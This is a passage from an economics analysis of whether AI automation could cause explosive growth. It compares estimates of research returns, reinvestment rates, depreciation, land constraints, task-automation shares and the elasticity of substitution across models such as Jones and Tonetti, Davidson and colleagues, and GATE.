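Returns may be higher than estimated, partly because a growing profession has to recruit people who are less suited to it, while a company can run as many copies of its best AI researcher as its chips can support. If the average quality of human researchers fell as their numbers rose, the historical counts overstate how much research input grew, and the true r is higher than the estimates. Most estimates for AI also count only improvements in initial training, leaving out gains from later training and better tools.

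The strongest reason to think returns are lower is that the historical data come from a period when computing grew very fast, and some algorithmic improvements work only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, helps large models far more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme model where capability equals training computing multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training computing. Suppose efficiency and computing start out equal and both rise tenfold. Capability rises a hundredfold, and the usual method attributes a tenfold gain to algorithms. But if only the algorithms had improved, capability would not have risen at all. The real effect is surely less extreme, but an r estimated this way would be too high for AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips.

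AI will probably also be better at some parts of research than at others, which could produce a burst of progress followed by a slowdown. If training a model takes two steps that cost the same, and AI makes one of them free, the total cost falls by half and then stops falling. Some steps can also improve only so much. For example, code that uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. AI is likely to do best where a computer can check the result quickly, as with faster code, and less well where a test requires a long training run, as with a new model design.

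The estimates also mostly leave out data as an input. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. If much of that progress came from companies paying for better training data, part of the apparently high return to research was a return to spending on data. AI might be able to produce such data itself, particularly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

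### What faster AI progress reveals

AI progress has sped up in the last few years. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. Chan and colleagues report that this length at first doubled about every seven months, and has doubled about every three months since 2024.

We can't calculate r from the faster pace alone, because r compares progress with research input, which also rose. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that the code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. They also quote a July 2026 report from OpenAI that the share of its research computing used to run coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. That share started at an unknown and probably low level, so total research input grew by much less than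 a hundredfold, but nobody outside the company can say how much it grew.

In the idea equation, technology (A) grows at the rate (research input)^λ / A^β, so a sudden speed-up is hard to interpret without knowing λ. Suppose algorithmic progress became twice as fast within a few months. Research input must have doubled if λ is 1, or quadrupled if λ is 0.5. β has almost no effect at first, because A has not had time to change much.

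The effect of β becomes visible only later, as algorithms improve. Once they are twice as efficient, the same research input produces progress at an eighth of the original speed if β is 3, but at 87 percent if β is 0.2. A fast pace that lasts for most of a year is therefore some evidence against a very low r in AI software, though it would be much better evidence if research input had stayed the same.

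Larger training runs could also explain the recent speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing used to train AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If it grew faster after 2024, AI could have taken on longer tasks sooner without faster progress in algorithms, but there is little public data on training since then. A moderate r with much more computing fits the speed-up almost as well as a high r does.

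### How far the thresholds move

The threshold of 13 percent automation assumes that r is 1 for software (r_S) and 5 for hardware (r_H). The table below shows the results of using other values in the same condition. The last column shows long-run growth if AI does 10 percent of tasks in every sector of an economy that would otherwise grow by 3 percent a year.

| Returns to research | Threshold, all sectors | Threshold, software and hardware research only | Growth at 10% automation |
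|---|---|---|---|
| r_S = 1, r_H = 5 | 13% | 17% | 11% |
| r_S = 1.8, r_H = 5 | 12% | 15% | 16% |
| r_S = 1, r_H = 1 | 28% | 50% | 4.2% |
| r_S = 0.32, r_H = 0.32 | 46% | no explosion | 3.5% |

The much-debated r for software hardly affects the first threshold, since raising it from 1 to 1.8 adds only 0.8 to a total of 7.53. The r for hardware gets far less attention but has a larger effect. Lowering it from 5 to 1 raises the threshold from 13 to 28 percent.

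Software's r matters much more when AI automates only software research. At r_S = 1.8, AI would have to do 56 percent of that research for progress to accelerate, and at 0.83, the Stockfish value, even full automation would not be enough. Fully automating both software and hardware research would also fall short if both had returns as low as the rest of the economy (bottom row). The total would be only 0.64, and growth could explode only if AI also took over work elsewhere.

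All the figures in the table assume σ = 1 across tasks, as the 13 percent does.

### How fast growth rises under full automation

With machines doing everything, r no longer decides whether growth accelerates, and its effect is on the date. Take the fully automated economy from earlier, with s = 0.2, B = 0.4 and δ = 5 percent, whose capital grows by 3 percent a year without new technology. Now suppose that each 1 percent of extra capital also raises productivity by r percent, because part of the capital does research. If k is the capital stock relative to its starting level, capital grows at the rate

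g = 0.2 × 0.4 × k^r − 0.05

For this rate to reach 30 percent, productivity has to rise by a factor of 4.4. That requires capital to grow by only about a third if r is 5, but a hundredfold if r is 0.32, and most of that hundredfold growth happens at modest rates.

| r | Capital needed, relative to the start | Years until capital grows by 30% a year | Years until a singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 101 times | 52 | 61 |
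| 1 | 4.4 times | 17 | 20 |
| 5 | 1.3 times | 3 | 4 |

The waiting time is inversely proportional to r, so using 0.25 instead of 0.32 for the whole economy would lengthen it from 52 years to 66. Output grows faster than capital in this example because productivity is also rising. Output growth starts at about 4, 6 and 18 percent a year in the three cases and reaches 30 percent after about 49, 14 and 1 years.

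These times are too short, because the example assumes that productivity follows capital without delay. In the idea equation, a larger research effort first raises the growth rate of technology, and the level catches up gradually. Suppose that research input is proportional to capital, λ is 1, and technology initially grows r times as fast as capital. Capital growth then takes roughly 70 years to reach 30 percent if r is 0.32, 30 years if r is 1, and 8 years if r is 5. The delay lengthens the wait by the largest proportion when r is high. However, an r of 5 is an estimate for chips alone, and no study has found returns close to that for a whole economy.

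## How much output is reinvested in AI capital, and what that capital yields

Even when research is very productive, the economy still has to invest in machines. In a fully automated economy whose technology stands still, growth is sB − δ, where s is the share of output reinvested, B is output per unit of capital, and δ is the depreciation rate. Growth therefore depends on s and B only through their product. An economy that reinvests 20 percent of its output and has a B of 1 grows as fast as one that reinvests 50 percent and has a B of 0.4, but people in the first economy can consume much more.

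If 5 percent of capital wears out each year, 20 percent growth requires the product sB to be 0.25, and 30 percent growth requires 0.35. Computing hardware loses its usefulness faster, so the table repeats the calculation for capital that depreciates 20 percent a year.

| Capital lost per year | Target growth | sB needed | s needed if B = 0.4 | s needed if B = 1 | B needed if s = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
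| 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 62.5% | 25% | 1.25 |
| 5% | 30% | 0.35 | 87.5% | 35% | 1.75 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.40 | 100% | 40% | 2.0 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.50 | impossible | 50% | 2.5 |

With B at 0.4, 30 percent growth would require people to live on an eighth of what the economy produces, and if capital wears out quickly, even reinvesting all output would not be enough. With B at 1, ordinary to high reinvestment rates are enough. The next table shows growth for a wider range of values. The first figure in each cell assumes 5 percent wear and the second 20 percent.

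| Share of output reinvested | B = 0.4 | B = 1 | B = 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% / −12% | 15% / 0% | 30% / 15% |
| 30% | 7% / −8% | 25% / 10% | 48% / 33% |
| 40% | 11% / −4% | 35% / 20% | 65% / 50% |
| 60% | 19% / 4% | 55% / 40% | 100% / 85% |

In a real AI economy, capital would wear out at a rate between the two, because chips need buildings and power supplies that last much longer. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a large AI campus costs $8.2 billion, about two thirds of it for computing equipment and one third for the building and its power supply. If the equipment loses 20 percent of its value a year and the rest loses 5 percent, the campus as a whole loses about 15 percent, and 30 percent growth requires an sB of 0.45.

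Fast depreciation lowers the growth rate at any given B, but it can't keep growth low if B keeps rising. In *Data-Driven Automation*, for example, AI systems learn from data that the economy produces as a by-product. Because this data doesn't wear out as machines do, machines keep getting more productive, and the model reaches a finite-time singularity even when capital depreciates quickly.

### Falling hardware prices

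Cheaper hardware has the same effect as a rising B. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, the pace Erdil and Besiroglu used, a constant budget buys 32 percent more capacity each year. In the long run, the stock of computing also grows by 32 percent a year, regardless of how fast hardware wears out.

Output grows that fast only if it depends mainly on computing. Take the economy that starts at 3 percent growth, with s at 20 percent, B at 0.4 and 5 percent wear. If all its capital were computing hardware, growth would reach 30 percent after about five years of falling prices. It would take about ten years if computing had a weight of one half in production and the other capital stayed at the same price. If the other capital were essential (σ below 1), further falls in the price of computing would eventually stop raising growth.

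A growth calculation can easily count obsolescence twice. Chips lose market value largely because newer ones are better, but an old chip that still runs does as much work as before. A calculation that already includes the falling price of new chips should therefore count only physical wear on the old ones.

### What determines output per unit of capital

The figure of 0.4 comes from today's economy. Jones and Tonetti start their simulation with a capital stock worth 2.5 years of output, which makes B 0.4. They get 2.5 by dividing a 20 percent investment rate by the sum of 3 percent growth and 5 percent depreciation. Any economy with these rates has the same ratio in the long run, so we can infer very little from it about what machines could produce without people.

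In their model, B also rises after full automation, because machines keep improving. If B started at 0.4 and rose by 4.1 percent a year, the speed at which machines improve in their slower scenario, growth would take 37 years to reach 30 percent. At the pace of the computer industry, about 10 percent a year, it would take between 15 and 16. (Their own simulations are faster in the end because growth also speeds up research.)

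The alternative is to calculate B by dividing the value of what a job produces in a year by the cost of a machine that does the job. A machine that costs $100,000 and produces $100,000 a year has a B of 1. If it also needs $150,000 of buildings and equipment, B is 0.4.

Erdil and Besiroglu get a B of 1.5 by assuming that each AI worker costs $15,000. They are most optimistic about the second kind of cost, the equipment each AI worker needs. In their model of the American economy, there is about $424,000 of capital per worker, and their formula implies that each worker produces roughly $113,000 a year. If every AI worker needed that much equipment too, B would be at most 0.27, even if the AI itself were free.

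B reaches 1.5 because the Cobb-Douglas function lets the economy use very many AI workers with very little equipment. Each has about $6,400 of ordinary capital, one sixty-sixth of what a human worker has now, and produces about $32,000 a year. Some work, such as accounting, needs little equipment when an AI does it, but a building site with one sixty-sixth of the usual machinery per worker would produce little.

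Erdil and Besiroglu cite a review of American studies that puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor between 0.45 and 0.87. They use it in a different argument, about tasks that people keep. Putting it into their calculation of B, with everything else unchanged and 5 percent wear, gives:

| Elasticity between AI workers and ordinary capital | B | Growth if s = 20% | s needed for 30% growth |
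|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (their assumption) | 1.5 | 25% | 23% |
| 0.87 | 1.17 | 18% | 30% |
| 0.45 | 0.49 | 5% | 72% |

At the low-end elasticity estimate of 0.45, AI workers that cost nothing would raise B only to 0.72, so 30 percent growth would still require the economy to reinvest almost half its output. The elasticity matters about as much as the price of AI workers, though it gets much less attention. The estimates come from economies in which the ratio of labor to capital changed slowly, and they may be too low for an economy that could redesign its factories around almost free labor. AI could also make equipment cheaper, but at an elasticity of 0.45, the price would have to fall very far for the economy to grow 30 percent a year without reinvesting so much.

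### What determines the reinvestment rate

People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, because an extra dollar is worth more to them now than it will be later. At 30 percent annual growth, income would be about 14 times as high in ten years. The growth formula in Korinek and Suh's model implies that households accept consumption growth of g only if the yearly return on capital, after depreciation, is θ + ηg, where θ is their impatience and η is their preference for even consumption over time. With θ at 2 percent and η at 2, households require a return of 8 percent when consumption grows by 3 percent a year, and 62 percent when it grows by 30 percent.

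A fully automated economy could offer a return of 62 percent. The return after wear is B − δ, so B would have to be 0.67, and households would then choose to reinvest 52 percent of output. In models of this kind, s approaches 1/η as returns get very high, which is half of output if η is 2 and a third if η is 3. A low saving rate is therefore not much of an obstacle in a model where households follow the rule in responding to returns.

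It isn't clear how much real households would save. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis describes two opposite reactions. People who expect to be richer spend more now and borrow against their future income, which reduces savings and raises interest rates, especially when companies want to invest a lot. People who worry about their jobs or their children's prospects save more, which keeps interest rates lower.

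The saving rate s also depends on who receives the income. A research roundup from Brookings, a Washington think tank, quotes the argument that AI could increase saving by making incomes less equal, because high-income households save a larger share. Suppose wealthy owners save half their income and everyone else saves a tenth. If the owners' share of all income rises from 30 to 60 percent, s rises from 22 to 34 percent. With B at 1 and 5 percent wear, growth rises from 17 to 29 percent, although neither group saves a larger share of its income. This seems a more plausible route to high reinvestment than a general decision to postpone consumption, since under full automation nearly all income would go to the owners of capital.

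Companies also decide how much to invest based on the profits they can keep, which can be much smaller than the benefit to society. In the economy with a B of 0.67, the full return is 62 percent. If investors kept a third of that, the household rule would give growth of about 9 percent instead of 30, with 21 percent of output reinvested. The gap between private profit and social benefit is largest for research, because competitors copy ideas and customers get much of the benefit. It is smaller for chips, because a company that buys a chip and rents it out keeps most of what the chip earns.

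Potlogea and Ho offer other reasons why companies might invest less than the amount GATE calculates as optimal. They may expect regulation or punitive taxes on unusually high profits, they don't know what it will cost to automate physical work, and they may copy other companies. Companies could also invest too much. Van Nieuwerburgh cites work on the AI race in which competition for future profits produces exceptionally large investments. Two companies may each build a data center to win the same customers, and society then gains less from the second one than its owner hoped to earn.

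### Rates in the models and in the data

Models of AI and growth assume very different reinvestment rates. Jones and Tonetti use 20 percent for all capital. Davidson and colleagues use 41 percent for ordinary capital plus another 25 percent for computing, and they call these rates unrealistic. The 13 percent threshold does not depend on the reinvestment rate, s, because s does not appear in the explosion condition. But once an economy is past the threshold, growth would rise more slowly at realistic rates. In a Y = BK economy with B at 1 and 5 percent depreciation, reinvesting 66 percent of output gives 61 percent growth, while reinvesting 20 percent gives 15 percent.

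Spending on AI is small compared with what these models assume, though it is large compared with past investment booms. In February 2026 the investment firm Apollo expected the companies with the largest data centers to invest about $646 billion during the year, or about 2 percent of American GDP (Fortune, 2026). Forecasts have risen since. By September, Van Nieuwerburgh put the figure for Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet at more than $800 billion, up from $97 billion in 2020. The analyst firm TrendForce, which also counts four Chinese companies, expects $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027 (Telecompaper, *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*). Those amounts are 0.9 percent and 1.4 percent of world output if the world economy produces $110 trillion a year, as GATE assumes for 2025.

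| Source | What it counts | Share of output |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Ordinary capital and computing | 41% + 25% |
| GATE | AI investment that would be optimal in 2025 | 24% |
| Jones and Tonetti | All capital | 20% |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | American AI data centers, average for 2025 to 2032 | 3.6% |
| Fortune | Largest data-center companies in 2026, relative to American GDP | 2% |
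| Telecompaper | Nine cloud companies in 2026, relative to world output | 0.9% |

The company totals are only a rough measure of AI investment because they include warehouses and other spending unrelated to AI and leave out smaller AI companies. Van Nieuwerburgh's 3.6 percent is a projection, based on $10.3 trillion in spending over eight years. That would make the AI buildout larger relative to the economy than the American canal, railroad, electrification, highway or telecommunications booms.

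TrendForce expects investment by the nine companies to grow by 60 percent in 2027. If it kept growing at that rate after 2027 and world output grew by 3 percent a year, investment would reach 25 percent of world output in six or seven years. The companies could not pay for that out of their current earnings. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows the combined investment of the five American companies on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they need to draw on other people's savings, which Van Nieuwerburgh describes them already doing through leases, joint ventures and private loans.

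More AI investment doesn't necessarily raise s, because the formula uses total investment and AI investment can replace other investment. Fortune quotes an economist's figures for the last quarter of 2025, when American investment in computers and communications equipment rose by 61 percent but investment in other equipment fell by 17 percent. Total business investment rose by only 2.6 percent. One quarter is too short to show that AI caused the fall.

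The spending also gives some indication of what investors expect. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, argue that the largest technology companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow as fast as their investment. They calculate that a productivity boom would have to make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive to justify the investment that forecasters project through 2027. Such a boom would be large for one sector but compatible with moderate growth in the whole economy. The model's more extreme scenarios depend on further booms that each have a 50 percent chance per year for two years. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* recommends reading those scenarios as unlikely extremes rather than forecasts. It also notes that people in the model save heavily because they are unsure whether a boom will come, so interest rates rise only moderately.

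### How fast AI computing is growing

Measured in computing power, the AI capital stock is growing much faster than one would expect from any of these spending shares. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025. Its *Data Insights* reports that the computing capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. That capacity grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT set off a rush to build. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the signs are not statistically significant and could reflect a pause before the next generation of chips.

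Capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) rose 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' basic computing power rose 2.6-fold. The first number is probably closer to the right input for a growth model, because it measures work that AI can do rather than raw arithmetic.

Most of this growth comes from bigger budgets. TrendForce expects the nine companies to spend 2.06 times as much in 2026 as in 2025, while new capacity has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that a dollar buys only about 20 percent more capacity each year, though the estimate is crude because the figures cover different companies and periods. If AI budgets stopped rising, new capacity would then grow by perhaps 20 percent a year instead of 150 percent. The current pace requires budgets to roughly double every year, which can't last long because AI's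 share of investment can't keep rising indefinitely.

An AI capital stock that grows 2.6-fold a year has not produced explosive growth because it still has very little weight in the economy. In a Cobb-Douglas model, AI capital with a weight of 1 percent adds about 1 percentage point to annual growth when it grows 2.6-fold a year. To produce 30 percent growth on its own, it would need a weight of about 27 percent, or 17 percent if it grew 4.6-fold a year.

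### Land and other inputs that people can't build

Fixed inputs such as land barely change the 13 percent threshold. When Davidson and colleagues give them a 10 percent share of production, the threshold rises only to 14 percent.

The explosion condition shows why the effect is so small. If land takes its 10 percent from labor, labor's weight falls from 0.6 to 0.5, and the contribution of AI workers who produce goods and services falls from 1 to 0.83. But research on software and hardware still contributes 6, because a chip that does twice as much work takes up no more land. The total therefore falls only from 7.53 to 7.37, and the threshold rises from 13.3 to 13.6 percent.

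Land matters more when less of the feedback comes from better chips and software:

| Where AI does tasks | Threshold without land | Threshold with a 10% land share |
|---|---|---|
| All four sectors | 13% | 14% |
| All four, with r = 0.32 for software and hardware | 46% | 50% |
| Production and general research | 65% | 73% |
| Production only | 100% | no explosion at any share |

In the last row, full automation is just enough to sustain steady growth without land, and with land, growth fades. The finding that land has little effect therefore depends on high returns to hardware research. If chips approached their physical limits, r_H would fall and the lower rows would become more relevant. Land would also have a larger effect if making and running chips required something scarce, because a larger economy could not buy chips in proportion to its output.

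The threshold also doesn't indicate how fast growth would slow. Suppose a fully automated economy has no new technology, and its capital initially grows by 30 percent a year after losing 5 percent to wear. If land has a 10 percent share, capital growth falls to 23 percent once the capital stock is ten times as large, and to 17 percent once it is a hundred times as large, so growth would stay very fast for about 20 years. If land has a 30 percent share, capital growth falls to 13 percent and 4 percent at those same sizes, and very fast growth would end within a few years.

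New technology can make up for this. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that with r at 0.32, growth in a fully automated economy still accelerates if the inputs that investment can expand have a combined weight above 0.68. Fixed inputs could therefore have a weight of up to 32 percent, far more than land has today. They also note that built-up areas cover only about 1.5 percent of the Earth's habitable land. They estimate that output could grow about a hundredfold before land ran out, even if each dollar of output kept using as much land as it does now. At 30 percent annual growth, that would take about 17.5 years. They put the chance that fixed inputs prevent explosive growth at 10 to 33 percent.

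Inputs that take a long time to expand could be a bigger problem than land. Van Nieuwerburgh considers reliable power, transmission lines and suitable sites as important to AI's expansion as better models and chips. More investment can eventually provide all of these, but if power lines take many years to build, they limit growth in the meantime much as a fixed input would. Erdil and Besiroglu use China as a benchmark for how fast a whole economy can build. China sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and briefly reached about 15 percent, so 30 percent growth would require building at twice China's peak rate. They consider this feasible because AI would help with the construction, which assumes that AI can do physical work by then.

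## What share of tasks must be automated, and how essential the rest are

How much an economy gains from more chips and factories depends on the share of tasks machines do and on the elasticity σ. Both numbers are uncertain, and studies define the share in several ways.

### Different ways to count automated tasks

Jones and Tonetti's figure of 81 percent for 2023 covers every kind of machine. Each task on their list counts equally, however much firms spend on it. The share is around half in retail and above 85 percent in the computer industry.

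Davidson and colleagues count only the tasks AI takes over from today's workers, so their figures start from zero. If AI took over 13 percent of the tasks people still did in 2023, it would reach their threshold, but Jones and Tonetti's share of automated tasks would rise only from 81 to 83.5 percent.

Potlogea and Ho note that full automation in their GATE model means AI could do any task, even if people still do many of them. For example, there may be too few chips to run that much AI.

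Korinek and colleagues separate what AI can do from how much people use it. They first estimate how much of the economy's work AI affects, weighting tasks by the wages firms pay for them. Then they estimate how often people use AI for that work, and how much of this use replaces a worker instead of helping one. For mid-2026, they put the affected share at 14 percent, based on how people use Claude at work, and assume that people use AI for a tenth of that work. AI is then involved in 1.4 percent of all work and does about 1 percent by itself. The table also shows their three scenarios for 2030 and the median answers from their August 2026 survey of 10,980 American adults.

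| | Work AI affects | Share of that work done with AI | All work done with AI | All work AI does alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 14% | 10% | 1.4% | 0.7% to 1.3% |
| 2030, modest | 20% | 20% | 4% | 2% |
| 2030, substantial | 30% | 40% | 12% | 9% |
| 2030, extreme | 50% | 60% | 30% | 27% |
| 2030, survey | 44% | 40% | 18% | 8% |

The 30 percent in the extreme scenario and the "almost half of today's cognitive work" in the paper's summary are the same amount of work, because cognitive occupations employ 62 percent of workers.

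The mid-2026 estimate of about 1 percent is far below the 13 percent threshold, which helps explain why AI has not visibly raised growth yet. The estimate is conservative because it leaves out tasks for which people rarely use Claude and relies on data from late 2025. It is also an average for the whole economy, and AI does a much larger share of the work at AI companies.

### What the Remote Labor Index measures

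The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures how often an AI agent's work on real, paid freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when the index appeared in October 2025. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

AI can therefore complete many whole projects that it could almost never complete a year earlier. But the index doesn't show that AI now does 41 percent of freelance work, let alone of all work, because it covers only work people can do remotely and doesn't measure how many clients use AI. Clients also still need someone to check the results if they can't tell in advance which projects will fail.

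A score for whole projects can rise much faster than the share of tasks AI can do. Suppose a project has ten steps, and any mistake ruins it. If mistakes are independent, an agent that completes 2.5 percent of projects gets 69 percent of the steps right, and one that completes 41.3 percent gets 92 percent right. The index is good evidence of rapid progress, but we can't use its score as f in a growth model.

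### What a given share is worth

Jones and Tonetti have a simple formula for the most that automation could achieve with a fixed set of tasks. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that made up a share x of the economy's costs, and nothing else changes. Output then rises by the factor

(1 / (1 − x))^(σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, and the formula gives the same result as saving time on a job. If 20 minutes of an hour-long repair become instantaneous, the mechanic can do 1.5 times as many repairs.

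Their main example is cognitive work, which they assume accounts for half of all pay, or about a third of GDP. If AI did all of it in unlimited quantities, output would rise by 50 percent at σ = 0.5, but by about 19 percent at σ = 0.3 (the paper reports 18). The next table applies the formula to larger shares.

| Share of costs automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
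| 80% | 2.0 times | 5 times | 125 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times | 100 times | 1 million times |

Raising the share of tasks automated from 95 to 99 percent doubles output at σ = 0.3 and raises it fivefold at σ = 0.5. The last few tasks matter so much because by then they are the only limit on production.

These gains are too small in one respect, because the formula leaves the other tasks as they were. People who lose their work to AI would have to stop working altogether. In the cognitive work example, half the workforce would become available for other jobs, and firms could also buy more ordinary machines. The gains would then be much larger:

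| What changes after AI takes over cognitive work | Output gain at σ = 0.3 | Output gain at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 19% | 50% |
| Workers move to the remaining jobs | 48% | 100% |
| Workers move, and other capital grows as fast as output | 169% | 300% |

Erdil and Besiroglu found that automating 90 percent of tasks could raise output 100-fold at σ = 0.5. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only a tenfold gain from automating tasks that account for 90 percent of costs. The results differ because Erdil and Besiroglu assume that all workers move to the remaining 10 percent of tasks.

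Real workers would change occupations more slowly. According to Korinek and colleagues, only 19 percent of unemployed cognitive workers who find a job find it outside cognitive occupations, and a software engineer cannot quickly become an electrician. In their extreme scenario, unemployment reaches 11.9 percent by 2030, and output is 32 percent higher than without AI. Solving their equations with full employment gives an output gain of about 43 percent.

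### A surge or lasting growth

Even when σ is below 1, automation can produce explosive growth for a while. If tasks that make up 95 percent of costs were automated without limit over ten years, output would grow by an average of 14 percent a year at σ = 0.3 and 35 percent at σ = 0.5. Over 20 years, the averages would be 7 and 16 percent. Growth would be considerably faster if workers could move to the remaining tasks. Labor receives about 60 percent of income, so if the remaining 5 percent of costs were all wages, the number of people doing those tasks could rise twelvefold. Output would then rise about 43-fold at σ = 0.3, or 21 percent a year over 20 years.

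But each of these gains happens only once. For explosive growth to last, people's share of the tasks has to keep shrinking toward zero. If the supply of machines keeps up and workers move freely, the output growth rate from automation equals the rate at which the human share shrinks, divided by (1 − σ). The earlier calculation for 30 percent growth from automation alone covered only σ = 0.3, and the table extends it to other values.

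| σ | Remaining human tasks automated each year | Human share left after 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 17% | 16% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 27% | 2% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 52% | 14% |

The last two columns show the share of people's initial work that they would still be doing. At σ = 0.5, people would still do more than a quarter of it after ten years of explosive growth, but almost none after 30 years. Growth of 30 percent a year therefore requires much less automation if it lasts a decade than if it lasts a lifetime.

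New kinds of work would slow the decline in the human share. Korinek and colleagues cite estimates by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that new tasks for people appeared about as fast as machines took over old ones between 1947 and 1987, and about half as fast between 1987 and 2017. If the later pattern continued, machines would have to take over existing tasks twice as fast as they would without new tasks for the human share to shrink at the rates in the table. But AI may learn new tasks almost as soon as they appear, which is why the extreme scenario includes no new work for people.

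### Tasks that people might always do

Jones and Tonetti consider full automation, a permanent set of human tasks, and a third case in which the share of tasks done by humans keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. The third case deserves more attention than it gets, because it can produce steady growth of about 20 percent a year without a singularity.

The outcome depends on a number they call Φ, which measures the strength of the feedback between automation, ideas and investment. Like the total in the explosion condition, it leads to a singularity if it is above 1. If it is below 1, income per person eventually grows at the rate

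population growth × Φ / (1 − Φ)

If machines keep improving as fast as they have in private business, Φ is 0.95. With 1 percent population growth, long-run growth is then 19 percent a year, though the economy takes a very long time to reach that rate. By then, machines would be taking over about 11 percent of the remaining human tasks each year.

The 19 percent figure is very sensitive to Φ. At 0.90, long-run growth would be 9 percent, and at 0.97 it would be 32 percent. Jones and Tonetti roughly estimate Φ from historical data. They divide the automation rate by (1 − σ), add the rate at which people improve at their tasks, and divide the sum by output growth. Their figures are 1.7, 0.5 and 3 percent. The next table repeats this calculation with different values of σ and the automation rate.

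| σ | Remaining tasks automated each year | Φ | Long-run growth of income per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 0.80 | 4% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | about 1 | very high, or a singularity |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 1.3 | singularity |
| 0.3 | 0.85% | 0.57 | 1.3% |
| 0.3 | 4% | 2.1 | singularity |

At the historical automation rate, Φ passes 1 when σ is about 0.32, barely above the value that Jones and Tonetti assume. So a small error in σ, or in ChatGPT's estimates of past automation, could change the long-run prediction from ordinary growth to a singularity. Bayesian Investor attributes the slow growth Jones predicts almost entirely to σ, but the table suggests that the automation rate matters at least as much. Raising that rate from 1.7 to 4 percent, the pace in the computer industry, doubles Φ, as does raising σ from 0.3 to about 0.7.

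It isn't clear which tasks would remain human forever. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some work for decades, such as negotiating a delicate business deal or playing professional sports. People play sports partly because audiences want to watch people, so better robots might never replace them. Business deals could remain human if the parties want someone they can hold responsible. In research, Jones notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. That role looks less permanent, since choosing what to calculate is the kind of judgment that AI systems are already acquiring.

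Bayesian Investor accepts that something might prevent the automation of sports or dementia care, but argues that these tasks aren't needed to expand production. He expects the weak links after 2030 to be mostly things like energy. This argument is sound for the growth of factories and data centers, but the growth of total output also depends on what people buy, because statisticians weight the growth of each part of the economy by its share of spending. Suppose 40 percent of spending goes to new machines, whose output grows by 40 percent a year, and 60 percent goes to human services that grow by 0.5 percent. Total growth is then about 16 percent. If the owners of the machines reinvested less and spent more on concerts and personal care, total growth would fall, even though machines could still build more machines. So total output can grow very fast even if a few services always require humans,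 as long as people keep investing a large share of their income in machines.

### How fast automation has to keep up with AI

Davidson and colleagues give a condition for a growth explosion despite bottlenecks. Each time the amount of AI rises by 1 percent relative to human labor, AI has to take over at least (1 − σ) percent of the tasks that people still do. (Their paper writes θ for this elasticity instead of σ.)

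The condition prevents AI from becoming too abundant to be useful. When σ is below 1, doubling the amount of AI on the same tasks more than halves its value per unit, so AI's share of income falls and further increases in AI add less and less to output. Giving AI new tasks raises its share again. If it takes over (1 − σ) percent of the remaining tasks for each 1 percent increase, the two effects balance once machines do most tasks, and more AI continues to raise output. For larger increases, the condition works out as follows:

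| σ | Remaining tasks AI must take over when it doubles | When it grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 38% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 68% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 44% |
| 0.9 | 7% | 21% |

At σ = 1, the automated share doesn't have to rise, so the 13 percent threshold can treat it as fixed. At σ = 0.5, AI that starts with 13 percent of tasks would have to do about 38 percent once it has doubled, and 72 percent after a tenfold increase.

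The condition is hard to meet when AI grows as fast as it does now. If AI labor grew 2.6-fold a year, as the basic computing power of AI chips does, and the human workforce stayed constant, AI would have to take over 38 percent of the remaining tasks each year at σ = 0.5, and about half of them at σ = 0.3. If AI grew by only 30 percent a year, the requirement at σ = 0.5 would fall to 12 percent a year. This matches the earlier table for lasting growth because output on this path grows as fast as AI.

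Computing power has grown faster than its range of uses. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s. Yet Jones and Tonetti find that the share of American business income paid for computers rose only from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3 percent. Computers took over many tasks, but not fast enough to make up for their falling price. If AI follows the same path, its share of income will start to fall while the amount of AI is still growing quickly. A rising share would be a sign that AI is taking over tasks fast enough to make up for its falling price.

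### The evidence on σ

Modelers disagree about σ, and the differences matter a great deal at high levels of automation. The last column uses Jones and Tonetti's formula with 95 percent of costs automated and nothing else changing.

| σ | Where the value comes from | Output with 95% automated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Bayesian Investor's account of Jones's model | 2.1 times |
| 0.3 | Jones and Tonetti | 3.6 times |
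| 0.5 | Korinek and colleagues | 20 times |
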